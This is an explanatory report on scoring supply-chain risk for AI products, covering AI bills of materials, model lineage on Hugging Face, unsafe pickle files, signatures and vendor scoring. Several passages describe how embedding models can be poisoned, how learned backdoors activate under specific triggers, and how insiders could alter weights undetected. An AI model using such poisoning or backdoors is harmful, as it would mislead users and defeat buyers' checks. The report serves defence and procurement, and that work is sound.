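# Supply-chain risk assessment for foundation models: how provenance gaps and third-party audits are scored

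## What an AI supply-chain risk score claims to measure

A supply-chain risk score for an AI product is a number, letter grade or tier that summarises evidence about the parts of the product its maker did not build. Procurement departments, security teams and specialist rating firms use such scores to decide which suppliers to accept and what to check first. Most organisations that offer an AI product build it on another developer's foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and reused in many products, and they inherit its flaws.

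Raters use "risk" to mean different things. Some estimate the chance of harm, some grade the defences against it, and some only measure how much a supplier has documented. A buyer who mistakes one for another may reject a sound component or trust a dangerous one.

### One assistant and what lies behind it

A customer might ask the assistant on a shoe retailer's website whether she can return boots after 40 days. A filter first screens the question for abuse and for attempts to hijack the system. Then an embedding model, which is fairly small, turns the question into a list of numbers so that software can compare it with other text by meaning. A database uses those numbers to find the most similar help pages. Ordinary code combines the question and those pages into one prompt and sends it over the internet to a foundation model, which runs on its developer's computers. The reply passes through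 a second filter before it reaches the customer.

The retailer wrote the help pages and a small amount of code. It pays per query to use the foundation model and never holds its files. It downloaded the embedding model from a public repository. That model is "open-weight", meaning anyone can obtain its weights, the millions of numbers set in training that determine how it behaves. Even so, its developer may have published almost nothing about the text it was trained on. Both models also depend on the people who collected and labelled their training data, the code depends on libraries that call other libraries, and a cloud provider runs most of the system.

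All of this is the assistant's AI supply chain, meaning the data, models, software, computing services and suppliers on which the product depends. Each scored item is a component. A supplier provides it, a buyer relies on it, and a rater, often the buyer's own security team, scores it. Raters choose how far back to trace the chain, and two who stop at different points are scoring different things, even if both reports carry the retailer's name. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), from Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, presents a taxonomy that starts with chips, power and cooling and ends at the user interface. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, divides the chain into data, models, applications and infrastructure.

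Lesser-known components matter as much as the foundation model. The Coalition for Secure AI points out that an attacker who poisons an embedding model can make the system retrieve wrong or harmful passages for particular queries. The retailer's assistant would then quote a false returns policy even though the hosted foundation model was working correctly.

To judge such a component, a rater wants its provenance, the record of where a model or dataset came from and what people did to it. A provenance gap is a part of that record that is missing or that nobody can verify. For example, a supplier may say a model was "trained on public web text" without listing the sources, so nobody can check the claim. Some suppliers now put the record into an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), a machine-readable list of a system's components and their origins.

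### Four quantities under one name

Suppose a rating firm gives the embedding model 72 out of 100 for supply-chain risk. That score could measure any of the quantities below, and the retailer needs to know which one before acting on it.

| What the score measures | A sentence it would justify | A sentence it would not justify |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated probability of an incident | "We put the chance that this model causes a security incident in the assistant at 3% over the next year." | "An incident would cost us little." |
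| Relative risk | "Review the embedding model before the logging library." | "The embedding model is twice as risky as the logging library." |
| Strength of controls | "The developer signs its files, and we check the signature before loading them." | "The model has no hidden backdoor." |
| Amount of disclosure | "The supplier has filled in 17 of the 20 fields we expect." | "The training data are clean." |

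A probability is the most demanding of these, because it needs a defined event and a defined period. To estimate it from history, a rater needs an incident rate, which is the number of incidents divided by the number of suppliers, components or deployments observed over a stated time. For AI components, the number of incidents is hard to get, and the number observed is often harder. However, others can check a probability against what happens. If a rater gives 3% to each of a thousand components, about 30 should have incidents within the year. If a hundred do, the rater's estimates were probably too low.

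A ranking can be good even if every probability behind it is ten times too high, because the order stays the same. But some component always ranks first, however safe the collection is. The retailer can therefore use a ranking to decide what to review first, but not to judge whether the risk is high or low.

A high control score supports a claim about risk only to the extent that the controls match the threats the buyer faces. A control is a measure that prevents, detects or limits harm, and each control works against particular threats. For example, checking a digital signature protects the retailer against someone who swaps the file after the developer signs it and before the retailer downloads it. The check does not protect against an attacker who poisoned the training data earlier, because the developer will have unknowingly signed the poisoned model.

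Of the four things a score can measure, disclosure is the furthest from harm. It is usually measured by a completeness score, the weighted share of expected documentation fields that a supplier has filled in. A supplier can fully document a model with serious problems or disclose little about a sound one. Disclosure is still useful because outsiders can check only what a supplier has published. A gap should make the rater less certain, but it isn't evidence of an attack. Because documentation is the easiest of the four to collect, raters are tempted to count completed fields and label the result "risk".

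### Likelihood, impact and the trouble with multiplying levels

Risk assessments usually start from likelihood, the chance that a stated event happens within a stated time, and impact, the size of the loss if it does. Under the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, organisations should document both, drawing on expected use, past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts the framework to foundation models.

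Both ingredients vary with exposure, meaning how widely and in what setting the buyer uses the component. A flaw in the embedding model is embarrassing if the assistant only quotes help pages, but much worse if the assistant can issue refunds.

Multiplying likelihood by impact makes sense when both are real quantities. For example, a 5% yearly chance of losing $500,000 is an expected loss of $25,000 a year. Raters seldom have such figures, so many rate likelihood and impact on scales of, say, 1 to 4 and multiply the levels. This isn't valid because the levels are ordinal, meaning they have an order but not the fixed distances that multiplication requires.

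Suppose likelihood level 2 covers yearly chances from 1% to 10%, and level 4 covers anything above 50%. Impact level 1 covers losses below $10,000, and level 2 covers losses from $10,000 to $1 million. A filter that wrongly blocks harmless questions might have an 80% chance of costing the retailer $5,000 in lost sales. Its score is 4 (likelihood 4 times impact 1), and its expected loss is $4,000. A leak of customers' addresses might have a 5% chance of costing $500,000. Its score is also 4 (2 times 2), but its expected loss is $25,000, more than six times as large.

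The scores can even rank a smaller risk above a larger one. If likelihood level 3 covers 10% to 50%, a 30% chance of losing $5,000 scores 3 times 1, or 3. A 0.5% chance of losing $900,000 scores only 1 times 2, or 2, but its expected loss is $4,500, compared with $1,500 for the first risk.

Better-chosen bands would reduce this problem but not remove it, because the numerals are only labels, and any increasing set of numbers would mark four ordered levels equally well. If the labels are 1, 2, 4 and 8, the blocked questions score 8 and the leak scores 4. If they are 1, 3, 4 and 5, the leak scores higher, by 9 to 5, although the retailer's situation hasn't changed. If each level stands for a tenfold step on both scales, the right operation is to add the levels. The blocked questions then total 5 (4 plus 1) and the leak totals 4 (2 plus 2), so the expected loss from the blocked questions is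 ten times that from the leak, although multiplying the levels gives a tie.

Levels can still be useful. A rater can keep the likelihood and impact levels separate and apply simple rules to them, for example that a person reviews anything with impact 4, whatever its likelihood. This can also make sense where good figures exist, because expected loss hides how large a single loss could be. A 0.1% annual chance of losing $25 million also comes to $25,000 a year, but the retailer might not survive the $25 million loss.

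One hosted model may serve thousands of products, so a single flaw can hurt all of them on the same day. Barrett and colleagues list correlated failures across high-stakes uses among the ways a foundation model could cause severe or catastrophic harm. The retailer's own expected loss leaves out these wider failures, but an insurer or a regulator has to count them. Barrett and colleagues also advise developers to track important risks that nobody can yet measure. An unknown likelihood should therefore stay marked as unknown on a scoring sheet, because entering it as a 1 would make the risk look low.

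### From supplier questionnaires to AI components

Buyers were scoring suppliers long before they bought AI. Traditionally, they send each supplier a questionnaire with questions such as whether it encrypts customer data, who can log in to its live systems, and when it last tested its backups. Each answer is an attestation, a formal statement that something is true, made by the supplier, which has the most to gain from a good score. Buyers who want more than attestations ask for a third-party audit, in which someone independent checks the supplier's claims or practices against stated criteria.

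In the 2010s, firms such as BitSight and SecurityScorecard built businesses on rating suppliers' security without relying on the suppliers for information. They look from outside for unpatched servers, expired certificates or malicious traffic from a company's network, and turn the findings into a number or a letter. The method covers thousands of companies cheaply but misses most of what happens inside their networks. Whether the ratings predict breaches is a separate empirical question.

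Neither instrument fits an AI model well. An outside-in rating describes a company, and a company with well-secured servers can still ship a model that it trained on poisoned data. A reviewer who doubts the supplier of an ordinary library can at least read the source code, but model weights can't be read that way. What a model has learned is spread across a vast number of weighted connections, as the Coalition for Secure AI explains, and a few carefully made training examples can plant a backdoor that activates only under specific conditions. A scanner may find malicious code in the embedding model's file, but it will not find a learned tendency to misread one competitor's name. The retailer has to test the model's behaviour to find that, and tests cover only a sample of the possible inputs.

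Organisations that use hosted models may know little or nothing about how a developer built a model, what data it used or how it updates the model, according to Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre. In their work, 78% of workshop participants said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain, and 28% had changed vendors over trust or compliance. The survey behind the workshop had 18 respondents from 13 organisations, so these percentages probably represent about 14 and 5 people. They are more useful as examples of the complaint than as estimates of how common it is.

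A score applies to the version of a model that the rater examined, so an update can make it out of date. The retailer's downloaded embedding model stays the same until the retailer replaces it, but the developer of the hosted model can change it without changing the product name. The assistant may then answer differently even though the retailer's code hasn't changed. Unless the buyer can tell which version it is using, it doesn't know whether the score still applies.

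### Scores and legal designations

"Supply-chain risk" is also a legal status in the United States, one that is not graded on a scale. In March 2026 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop contract terms against using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Quartz (2026) reported that no American company had received the label before.

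The department used two statutes, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713. The first concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, while the second refers to "any person". Both require officials to find that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Neither definition sets a numerical threshold.

On 27 August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), held the § 3252 designation unlawful and vacated it in a final judgment. But on 25 September the D.C. Circuit, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), upheld the exclusion under § 4713 by a 2–1 vote. The majority reasoned that restrictions built into Claude had already stopped it from doing some tasks for government users, and that the department could not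 be sure it would perform as needed. The Pentagon may therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to do so.

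The memorandum behind the § 3252 designation used the term "risk level". By its account, the level rose as Anthropic insisted on its terms, allegedly claimed a role in approving operations, spoke to the press and questioned a military use of Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government later conceded the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. A buyer can reasonably worry about whether a supplier will perform, but that risk is different from a poisoned dataset or an unsigned file. A rater should record the designation in a separate field, as a legal restriction on certain work, and change the security score only on separate evidence. The restriction would matter to a shoe retailer, for example, if it used Claude to fulfil a Pentagon order for boots.

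## Listing the models, data and software to be scored

A rater can't score a component that isn't listed. The rater therefore first decides where the system ends and lists every model, dataset and piece of software inside that boundary, with its exact version. The rater then records which models and datasets each model came from, and marks any information that nobody could find.

For the shoe retailer's assistant, a sensible boundary includes every part that handles a customer's question, the help pages, and the libraries that the retailer's code calls. The list ends with one row for the cloud provider as a supplier and leaves out the provider's chips and cooling. The retailer should record that exclusion, or a later reader may think the chips and cooling were examined and had no problems.

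### Scoring a company, a model version or a deployed system

Scoring a company takes less work than scoring each of its products, because one score covers dozens of them, but a careless release then benefits from the company's good reputation. Documentation can vary widely within one firm. *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation, Supply Chain* (Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues, 2025) examined model cards, the pages on which developers describe a model's purpose, training data and limits. An OpenAI model with 5.8 million downloads had an almost empty card. For two Microsoft models, staff at Hugging Face, the public repository that hosts them, wrote the cards.

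A score for one model version describes particular files, so many buyers can share it. But it leaves out each buyer's exposure, such as whether their assistant can issue refunds. Buyers may also apply the score to a fine-tuned copy, which has been trained further on new data, even though fine-tuning can remove a model's safety protections.

A score for the deployed system is the most relevant to the retailer's decision, but other buyers can't reuse it, and it goes out of date when any part changes. It also doesn't show which part of the assistant is weak.

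The best compromise is probably to give each model version its own row and link it to two other records. A supplier record holds ownership, contracts and legal restrictions, and a deployment record holds what the assistant can do and who uses it.

### The G7 minimum elements

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, which brings together the seven countries' cybersecurity agencies, published a checklist called "SBOM for AI". An SBOM, or software bill of materials, is an ingredient list for a program. The checklist describes its elements as "not mandatory" and says it creates no new requirement, standard or law. The official lists contain 50 elements in seven clusters, although Friedman and Leiserson (2026) count 48 in *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology.

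| Cluster | Elements | What it would record for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who compiled the list, when and with which tool |
| System level properties | 9 | The assistant's parts, and how a customer's question moves between them |
| Models | 13 | The identity, origin and training of each model |
| Datasets properties | 10 | The identity, source and sensitivity of the data behind each model |
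| Infrastructure | 2 | Supporting software, and a link to any hardware list |
| Security properties | 4 | Controls, certifications, security contacts and known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results, and operating figures such as uptime |

Five of the model elements identify the model by name, identifier, version, timestamp and producer. Two more record a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and the algorithm that produced it. Changing even one byte of the file changes the hash. Further elements cover the model's architecture and size, inputs and outputs, training methods, licence and links to outside documents. The last element, the description, covers the model's abilities, known weaknesses and lineage, which is the set of models it descends from. Lineage therefore has no model element of its own, though a dependency element in the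 metadata cluster can also record that one component derives from another.

For a dataset, the list includes a name, an identifier, a hash and a licence. The description element gives the dataset's purpose, such as pre-training or evaluation, and the content element gives its subject and format. Provenance covers the original sources, the collection method, any cleaning and labelling, and, for synthetic data, how the data were generated. The remaining elements are statistical properties, sensitivity (for example, whether the data include personal, copyrighted or medical material) and dependencies, which are the tools and earlier datasets used to produce the dataset.

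An AI system is also software, so the G7 elements supplement a normal SBOM. The current baseline for SBOMs is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its foreign partners published on 29 July 2026. It has 17 data fields, eight about components and nine about the SBOM itself. Under the baseline, an SBOM should also cover every component, including the dependencies of dependencies.

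CISA also asks authors to state whether a missing item is unknown to them or withheld, which helps a rater judge whether to request it. The retailer can ask for the embedding model's data sources under a confidentiality agreement if the developer is withholding them, but asking won't help if the developer never kept a record.

### CycloneDX and SPDX

In CycloneDX, one of the two dominant file formats, a model is a component of type "machine-learning-model". OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* recommends identifying a Hugging Face model by its commit hash, a code that marks one saved state of the repository. Separate fields name the manufacturer, which built the model, and the supplier, which distributes it. A "pedigree" section lists the model's ancestors, each of which may have its own bill of materials. Datasets can be described inside the model's entry or in separate entries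 linked to it, which avoids repetition when several models share a dataset.

SPDX, a Linux Foundation format, has treated models and datasets as separate packages since version 3.0. It links them with labelled relationships such as "trained on" and "descendant of".

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) can satisfy the format and still contain very little information. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran an automatic generator on 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads. Every AIBOM gave the model's name, version and package address, but only 73% gave a licence and 39% named any dataset. Nearly all had a description, but only 211 descriptions (0.22%) were more than placeholder text.

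Some fields, including intended use, were empty in every file. The generator is probably part of the reason, because Hugging Face's model-card template has a section for uses. An empty field in a generated AIBOM means that the tool didn't find the information, but a person still might.

### Reconstructing lineage on Hugging Face

Stalnaker and colleagues tested how complete an inventory can be when it is built from public records. In July 2024, they collected metadata on 760,460 models and 175,000 datasets. They extracted the base models and datasets that owners had declared, standardised the names, and used Hugging Face's redirects to resolve shortened or outdated ones. Then they drew a graph with an arrow from each parent model to its child. The graph shows only declared relationships, so a model with an undisclosed parent looks like an original.

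Even so, the chains were long. *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face*, Stalnaker's shorter account of the same work, reports 53,151 chains from a root model to a final descendant. The average chain had 6.2 models, and the most common length was three. One chain had 40 models, and a single account owned 39 of them. An inventory that stops at the immediate parent would miss the root of even a three-model chain.

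The researchers could not match 2,501 base-model declarations or 34,159 dataset declarations to anything public on the site. In 16,477 cases, an owner gave a base model's name without saying whose it was. "Roberta-base", for example, usually means Facebook's model, but 39 other models had the same name. In 675 cases, a model was listed as its own parent.

Only 37.8% of models declared a licence in machine-readable form. To see what the automatic search had missed, one researcher read the cards of 100 popular models with no licence tag and found a licence elsewhere for 15 of them. Nine of those required following a link to the code-hosting site GitHub. The other 85 models apparently had no stated licence.

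Stalnaker offers a good explanation for why the errors last. In ordinary software, the dependency list is also the installation list, so a wrong entry makes the program fail, and somebody fixes it. A model still runs when its card names the wrong parent, so a rater should treat a declared parent as the owner's attestation until someone checks it.

These figures are from 2024, and the repository has grown quickly. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) mapped family trees across 1.86 million models, and Erfan and colleagues counted 2.94 million in 2026. The proportions may have changed, but only 39% of generated AIBOMs name a dataset, which suggests the problem remains.

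### A partial entry for the embedding model

The retailer's entry for its embedding model might look like this, with an invented developer and using some of the G7 elements.

| Element | What the retailer records | State |
|---|---|---|
| Model name | larkfield-embed-small | Filled |
| Model producer | Larkfield AI | Filled |
| Model version | Full commit hash of the downloaded copy | Filled |
| Model hash value | Fingerprint the retailer computed from the weights file | Filled |
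| Model license | Apache-2.0 | Filled |
| Model description: lineage | "Fine-tuned from roberta-base", with no owner or version | Unverifiable |
| Dataset description | "Public web text and customer-service chats" | Unverifiable |
| Dataset provenance | Withheld: Larkfield cites agreements with its data providers | Empty |
| Dataset hash | Unknown | Empty |
| Dataset license | Unknown | Empty |

The retailer can use the filled rows to confirm which file it is running, but not whether the file is safe. The licence may also be invalid, because Larkfield may not have had the right to grant it. Stalnaker found that the declared licence differed between parent and child in 24% of 274,104 pairs. Some of those differences are lawful, but the retailer can't check its own case without knowing which "roberta-base" Larkfield used.

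Both the unverifiable and the empty rows are provenance gaps, but they need different handling. Larkfield could resolve the lineage row in one email by naming the parent model's owner and commit. The dataset rows may never be resolved, and the completeness score determines how much they count against the model. The retailer should keep the vague answers in Larkfield's own words, because changing "roberta-base" to "FacebookAI/roberta-base" would record a guess as fact.

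### How an inventory goes wrong

An accurate list can become wrong without anyone editing it. If the retailer records a library as "latest", or a model by its repository's main branch, the entry points to different files after each update. Recording a commit hash prevents this for downloaded models. For a hosted model, the retailer can record a dated version name if the developer offers one. Otherwise it can only note the date of its tests and treat the version as unknown. CISA wants a new SBOM for every software update, but acknowledges that cloud services may change so often that this would overwhelm the producer and the operator.

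If researchers find a backdoor in one version of a base model, the retailer needs to know whether its embedding model descends from that version. It can't tell from a listing that omits the base model's name or version. Even OWASP CycloneDX's own example of a fine-tuned Llama model gives no version for Meta's base model.

A reseller may sell a "retail AI engine" that passes each question to another developer's model. If the retailer lists only the reseller, it may count two suppliers as independent when both depend on the same model, and this concentration matters when a rater combines scores. The retailer could also miss a legal restriction on the underlying model, such as the Pentagon's on Claude.

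Friedman and Leiserson therefore want one field for the organisation that provided the model and another for the organisation that created it. CISA similarly replaced "supplier name" with "component producer" because the old term was ambiguous for distributors. CISA allows one producer per component, whereas the G7 guidance allows several for a model, since one company may train it and another fine-tune it. The G7 approach fits fine-tuned models better, provided the entry records who did what.

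### Whether to make AIBOMs compulsory

The best argument for requiring inventories is that they save time in an emergency. When a dataset turns out to be poisoned, buyers with a searchable inventory can quickly check whether they are affected, instead of writing to every supplier and waiting. A mandate could also correct a market failure, since buyers can't reward careful suppliers if they can't tell them from careless ones. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets a precedent by requiring manufacturers of products with digital elements to include a software bill of materials (SBOM) in their technical documentation.

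The burden of producing a first AIBOM is a weaker objection than it used to be. *AIGen* (2026) reports that tools can generate AIBOMs with negligible performance overhead, but that maintaining them reliably at scale remains difficult. Friedman and Leiserson warn that if customers and regulators ask for different fields, vendors will also have to present much the same data in several forms.

Confidentiality is harder to resolve, because the developers of many of the largest commercial models treat training data and lineage as trade secrets. A mandate could let them mark those fields as withheld, but buyers would then have the least information about the models they use most. Sometimes buyers can ask a narrower question instead, such as whether the developer's data collection complied with privacy law. A European company might accept a third party's assurance of this without seeing the sources.

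Some critics expect the software bill of materials (SBOM) for AI to become paperwork that nobody uses. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group accepts that an SBOM for AI is not sufficient alone and has to feed into tools such as vulnerability scanners. Placeholder descriptions like those on Hugging Face could easily satisfy a rule that checks only whether fields are filled in.

Friedman and Leiserson would first require producers to know what is in their products, keep track of what they don't know, and answer customers' questions. They would require a shareable AIBOM only after industry and government had agreed on its minimum contents. This avoids writing an immature standard into law, but until the AIBOM is required, buyers would have to trust suppliers' attestations about records they can't see.

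A narrow mandate could probably start sooner. It would cover exact versions, file hashes, immediate parents and original developers, with every gap marked as unknown or withheld. Buyers need these fields to find a compromised component, and both formats can already hold them. Broader elements such as "security controls" should wait, because suppliers don't yet have a common way to describe them.

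## Scoring the security of a foundation model

A rater can examine the files of the retailer's open-weight embedding model but not those of the hosted foundation model. The rater has to score the hosted model on what its developer discloses and how the service behaves, so the two models need separate scoring sheets. On a single sheet, the embedding model would tend to lose points for being open to inspection, because outsiders can report suspicious files only when they can see them.

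### Model files that can run code

A model file needs to store millions of numbers and a description of how to arrange them. But PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models, saves files by default in the pickle format, which stores a list of instructions for rebuilding whatever the developer saved. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that those instructions can import and call ordinary Python functions, so loading the file can run an attacker's code. On the retailer's server, that code could copy customers' addresses before the model had processed any questions.

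Safer formats hold only data. The best known is safetensors, which Hugging Face developed, but it hasn't replaced pickle. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created in the year to June 2026 and found pickle-based models in 929 (9.3%), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

Safer file formats still leave other ways for code to run. GGUF, a format for running language models efficiently, can include a chat template. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT-GGUF-101* warns that this template may run code if software processes it outside a sandbox (a sealed-off environment). Unit 42, a research team at the same company, found three AI libraries that could run code from a model's metadata. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 flaw in a supposedly safe format for the Keras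 toolkit that let a malicious file run code on loading, even with "safe mode" on. The paper also points out that a weights-only file leaves the buyer to get the model's architecture and other supporting code elsewhere, and that code needs checking too.

Some models need their own Python code to load. In Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, a user allows this with the "trust_remote_code" setting, and the library then downloads and runs the code. Storing the weights as safetensors doesn't protect against anything harmful in that code. If the retailer needs such a model, someone should read the code and pin the download to the commit they read.

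All of these are hazards, meaning things that could cause harm. Whether a hazard matters to the retailer depends on what the retailer's program does. Suppose Larkfield publishes the embedding model both as a safetensors file and as an older pickle file. The pickle file can't harm the retailer if the assistant never loads it, so the score should cover only the repository files in use.

### Signatures, hashes and hidden behaviour

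The retailer can use the hash in its inventory to detect any later change to the weights file on its servers, but not a swap made before the download. To detect an earlier swap, it needs a hash from Larkfield, published somewhere that an intruder in the model repository couldn't also edit.

A digital signature is more convenient, because the retailer can check any number of files with one public key that it obtained from Larkfield earlier. But Hugging Face cautions that a signature shows only where a file came from. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, changing a few weights may have little visible effect, but changes beyond some threshold can alter a model's behaviour dramatically. It therefore wants developers to sign the copies they save during training and to verify each one before the next stage. A signature added only at release would not reveal that an insider had altered the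 weights the week before.

A rater should give full credit for signing only if the buyer checks the signature. Larkfield may sign every file it releases, but the signatures don't protect a retailer whose software never checks them.

Signatures and file scans cannot rule out a learned backdoor, and tools that monitor a model as it runs may not be designed to find one either. Digregorio and colleagues built RE-MOAT to detect unexpected use of files, networks and other programs, and they explicitly exclude attacks on a model's predictions. For example, an embedding model that always retrieves an outdated returns policy does nothing unusual to the computer it runs on.

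Assessors should record a clean scan as "no malicious code found" and enter tests of the model's behaviour separately. Some ratings, such as RiskRubric, are based on these behavioural tests.

### Evidence for a hosted model

The retailer never loads the hosted model's file, so any malicious code in the file would run on the developer's computers. The retailer depends on the developer to keep those computers secure and the model unaltered. Some suppliers' answers about this are much more useful than others.

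| Evidence | A weak answer | A stronger answer |
|---|---|---|
| Access controls | "We follow industry best practice." | Separate keys with limited permissions, which the retailer has tried out |
| Protection of weights | "Our models are encrypted." | Few staff with access, signed weights and logs that reveal tampering, all checked by an outsider |
| Change notices | "We continually improve our models." | Fixed version names and a promised notice period |
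| Vulnerability handling | An email address for reports | Response deadlines and dated records of past fixes |

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends giving each person or program only the access it needs and regularly replacing API keys, the passwords that programs use to call a model. The retailer can test part of this by creating, restricting and cancelling a key for the assistant, but it can't see how many of the developer's staff can change the model.

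That matters because different teams usually handle training, fine-tuning and deployment, and they store the model in separate places between stages. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that loose storage permissions or inadequate signing could let an insider alter the weights and compromise many products undetected. Encryption does little against this threat, since the insider may have a legitimate key. It works better against theft, which mainly hurts the developer but can also harm the retailer, because a thief can study the copy at leisure for prompts that make the hosted version misbehave.

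A useful change notice covers new weights, changes to the filters around the model, and changes to its standing instructions, since any of these may alter the assistant's answers. The retailer can partly check for unannounced changes by sending the same 200 questions every week. It should first send them several times to one version to learn how much the answers vary by chance.

The number of published vulnerabilities is a poor measure of how well a developer handles them, because a developer with twelve may simply be more open than one with none. The time from report to fix is a better measure, if the developer gives both dates. Hosted models have an advantage here because one fix reaches every customer at once, whereas each user of a downloaded model has to replace their own copy. But a fix may also change how the model answers, which is another reason for customers to want notice of fixes.

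Most of this evidence concerns the strength of controls, and much of it is the supplier's own attestation. A security certificate can support some of the answers if its scope includes the systems that store and run the model. If the developer doesn't answer a question, the assessor should record "unknown". A hosted model shouldn't earn a good score just because there was no file to scan.

### Endor Labs' score, factor by factor

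Endor Labs, a software security company, publishes the criteria behind its scores for models on Hugging Face. It uses 23 factors in four categories, and only five factors are in the "security" category. The last column of the table gives a judgement of how much each factor reveals about security. Spaces are applications hosted on Hugging Face.

| Category | Factor | Effect on score | Bearing on security |
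|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | Downloads, likes, Spaces using the model | More is better | Weak, and also a measure of exposure |
| Popularity | Linked paper or GitHub repository | Raises it | Weak: gives a reviewer more to read |
| Activity | Discussion posts, pull requests | Raise it | Weak: a post may be a complaint |
| Operational | Reputable provider | Raises it | Some: makes deliberate malice less likely |
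| Operational | Recently created model | Lowers it | Some: people have had less time to find problems |
| Operational | Authorisation or extra steps for access | Lowers it | None: measures convenience |
| Operational | Licence information and type | Clear, permissive licences are better | None: a legal matter |
| Operational | Metrics and evaluation results | Raise it | None, unless the tests cover security |
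| Operational | Information on datasets, base model and training | Raises it | Indirect: helps trace a compromised ancestor |
| Security | Safetensors files | Raises it | Strong, if the buyer loads them |
| Security | Pickle, Keras, executable or Python files | Lowers it | Strong, but inferred from file names |
| Security | Custom code on loading | Lowers it | Strong |
| Security | Author's name resembles a popular provider's | Lowers it | Strong: may indicate impersonation |
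| Security | Example code in the README | Lowers it | Slight: matters only if someone runs it |

Endor Labs identifies file types from file names without inspecting the contents. This is quick and can warn a buyer about a risky format before anyone downloads the file, but it can't distinguish a malicious pickle file from an ordinary one. File names can also misidentify the format. Qin and colleagues found 10,125 files with extensions that suggested pickle, but at least 580 of them didn't need pickle to load. A file can also contain code that its name doesn't suggest.

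A model gets only one deduction for pickle, Keras and executable files, even if it contains all three. The limit makes sense for a rough warning about format, since one such file is enough to run code. It also means the score can't show how many files a reviewer needs to check.

The method seems to have changed. At launch, George Apostolopoulos, a founding engineer at Endor Labs, said its scans checked for problems within the weights, according to SecurityWeek's *New Scoring System Helps Secure the Open Source AI Model Supply Chain*. The current documentation doesn't describe such a check. A buyer comparing an old score with a new one should find out which criteria produced each.

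Apostolopoulos argued for scoring reputation because he thought the main danger was models built to do harm, and that a good evaluation should therefore pick out those with a low reputation. This is reasonable for a first pass over thousands of unknown uploads, because an established company has more to lose than an anonymous account. But reputation belongs to the provider, so an attacker who takes over a trusted account benefits from it, and a reputation score can't be used to detect honest mistakes.

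The final score is a weighted sum, and Endor Labs doesn't publish the weights. Because the categories are added together, a popular model can score well despite a dangerous file format. Suppose the four categories were weighted equally and each scored out of 10. A famous model available only as a pickle file might get 10 for popularity, 9 for activity, 8 for operations and 3 for security, an average of 7.5. Larkfield's new model, with safetensors files and no custom code, might get 2, 2, 6 and 10, an average of 5. The retailer would do better to read the security factors separately and treat the rest as background.

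### Where flagged models end up

A warning about a model protects buyers only if they act on it. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) looked for uses of 16,977 Hugging Face models that had warnings in a public database run by the security company Protect AI. The warnings concerned code that runs when a model is loaded, unsafe operations while it is in use, and backdoors in its architecture. The researchers searched GitHub for each model's exact name, used Hugging Face's records to find models fine-tuned from it, and searched the code of Spaces, which are apps hosted on Hugging Face.

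| Where they looked | Flagged models found there | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 places in 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Fine-tuned derivatives | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derivatives |
| Deployed applications (Spaces) | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

A program can contain a model's name without loading the model. The most frequently mentioned model, with 976 mentions in 350 repositories, was a tiny one that Hugging Face made for testing. The search also misses programs that assemble a model's name while running, so the totals could be higher or lower than actual use.

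Nguyen and colleagues then examined 1,156 non-test Python files more closely. Developers did not verify a hash or check where a model came from in any of the recurring patterns. The researchers also traced how programs used certain flagged models, and found 553 cases where the code loaded one in a way that matched its warning. Of these, 533 involved code that runs on loading. In 272 of those, the developer called a function that has no built-in safeguard, and in the other 261 the developer left a safeguard unused or switched it off. Some of the 261 may be harmless, because Transformers normally loads a safetensors copy if one exists, even when the developer hasn't asked for it.

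A warning marks a hazard, or a possible one. Exposure comes from a program that loads the file, and it grows with what that program can access. An incident happens only when something goes wrong, such as the file running code that steals a password. Nguyen and colleagues measured possible exposure and say their figures don't imply that anyone exploited these models. Reporting the 21,313 mentions as the same number of incidents, or even of vulnerable products, would be a mistake.

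### How often a warning is right

Protect AI's database, which Palo Alto Networks now hosts, distinguishes "unsafe" from "suspicious" results. Protect AI's *PAIT-PKL-101* explains that suspicious code in a pickle file has "not been conclusively determined to be malicious". Even the "unsafe" label is often wrong. JFrog (2025), a software security company, analysed every model that Hugging Face marked unsafe because of pickle scanning and found that more than 96% of the warnings were false alarms. JFrog sells a rival scanner, so it had a reason to look for faults, but academic researchers have since reported similar findings among popular models.

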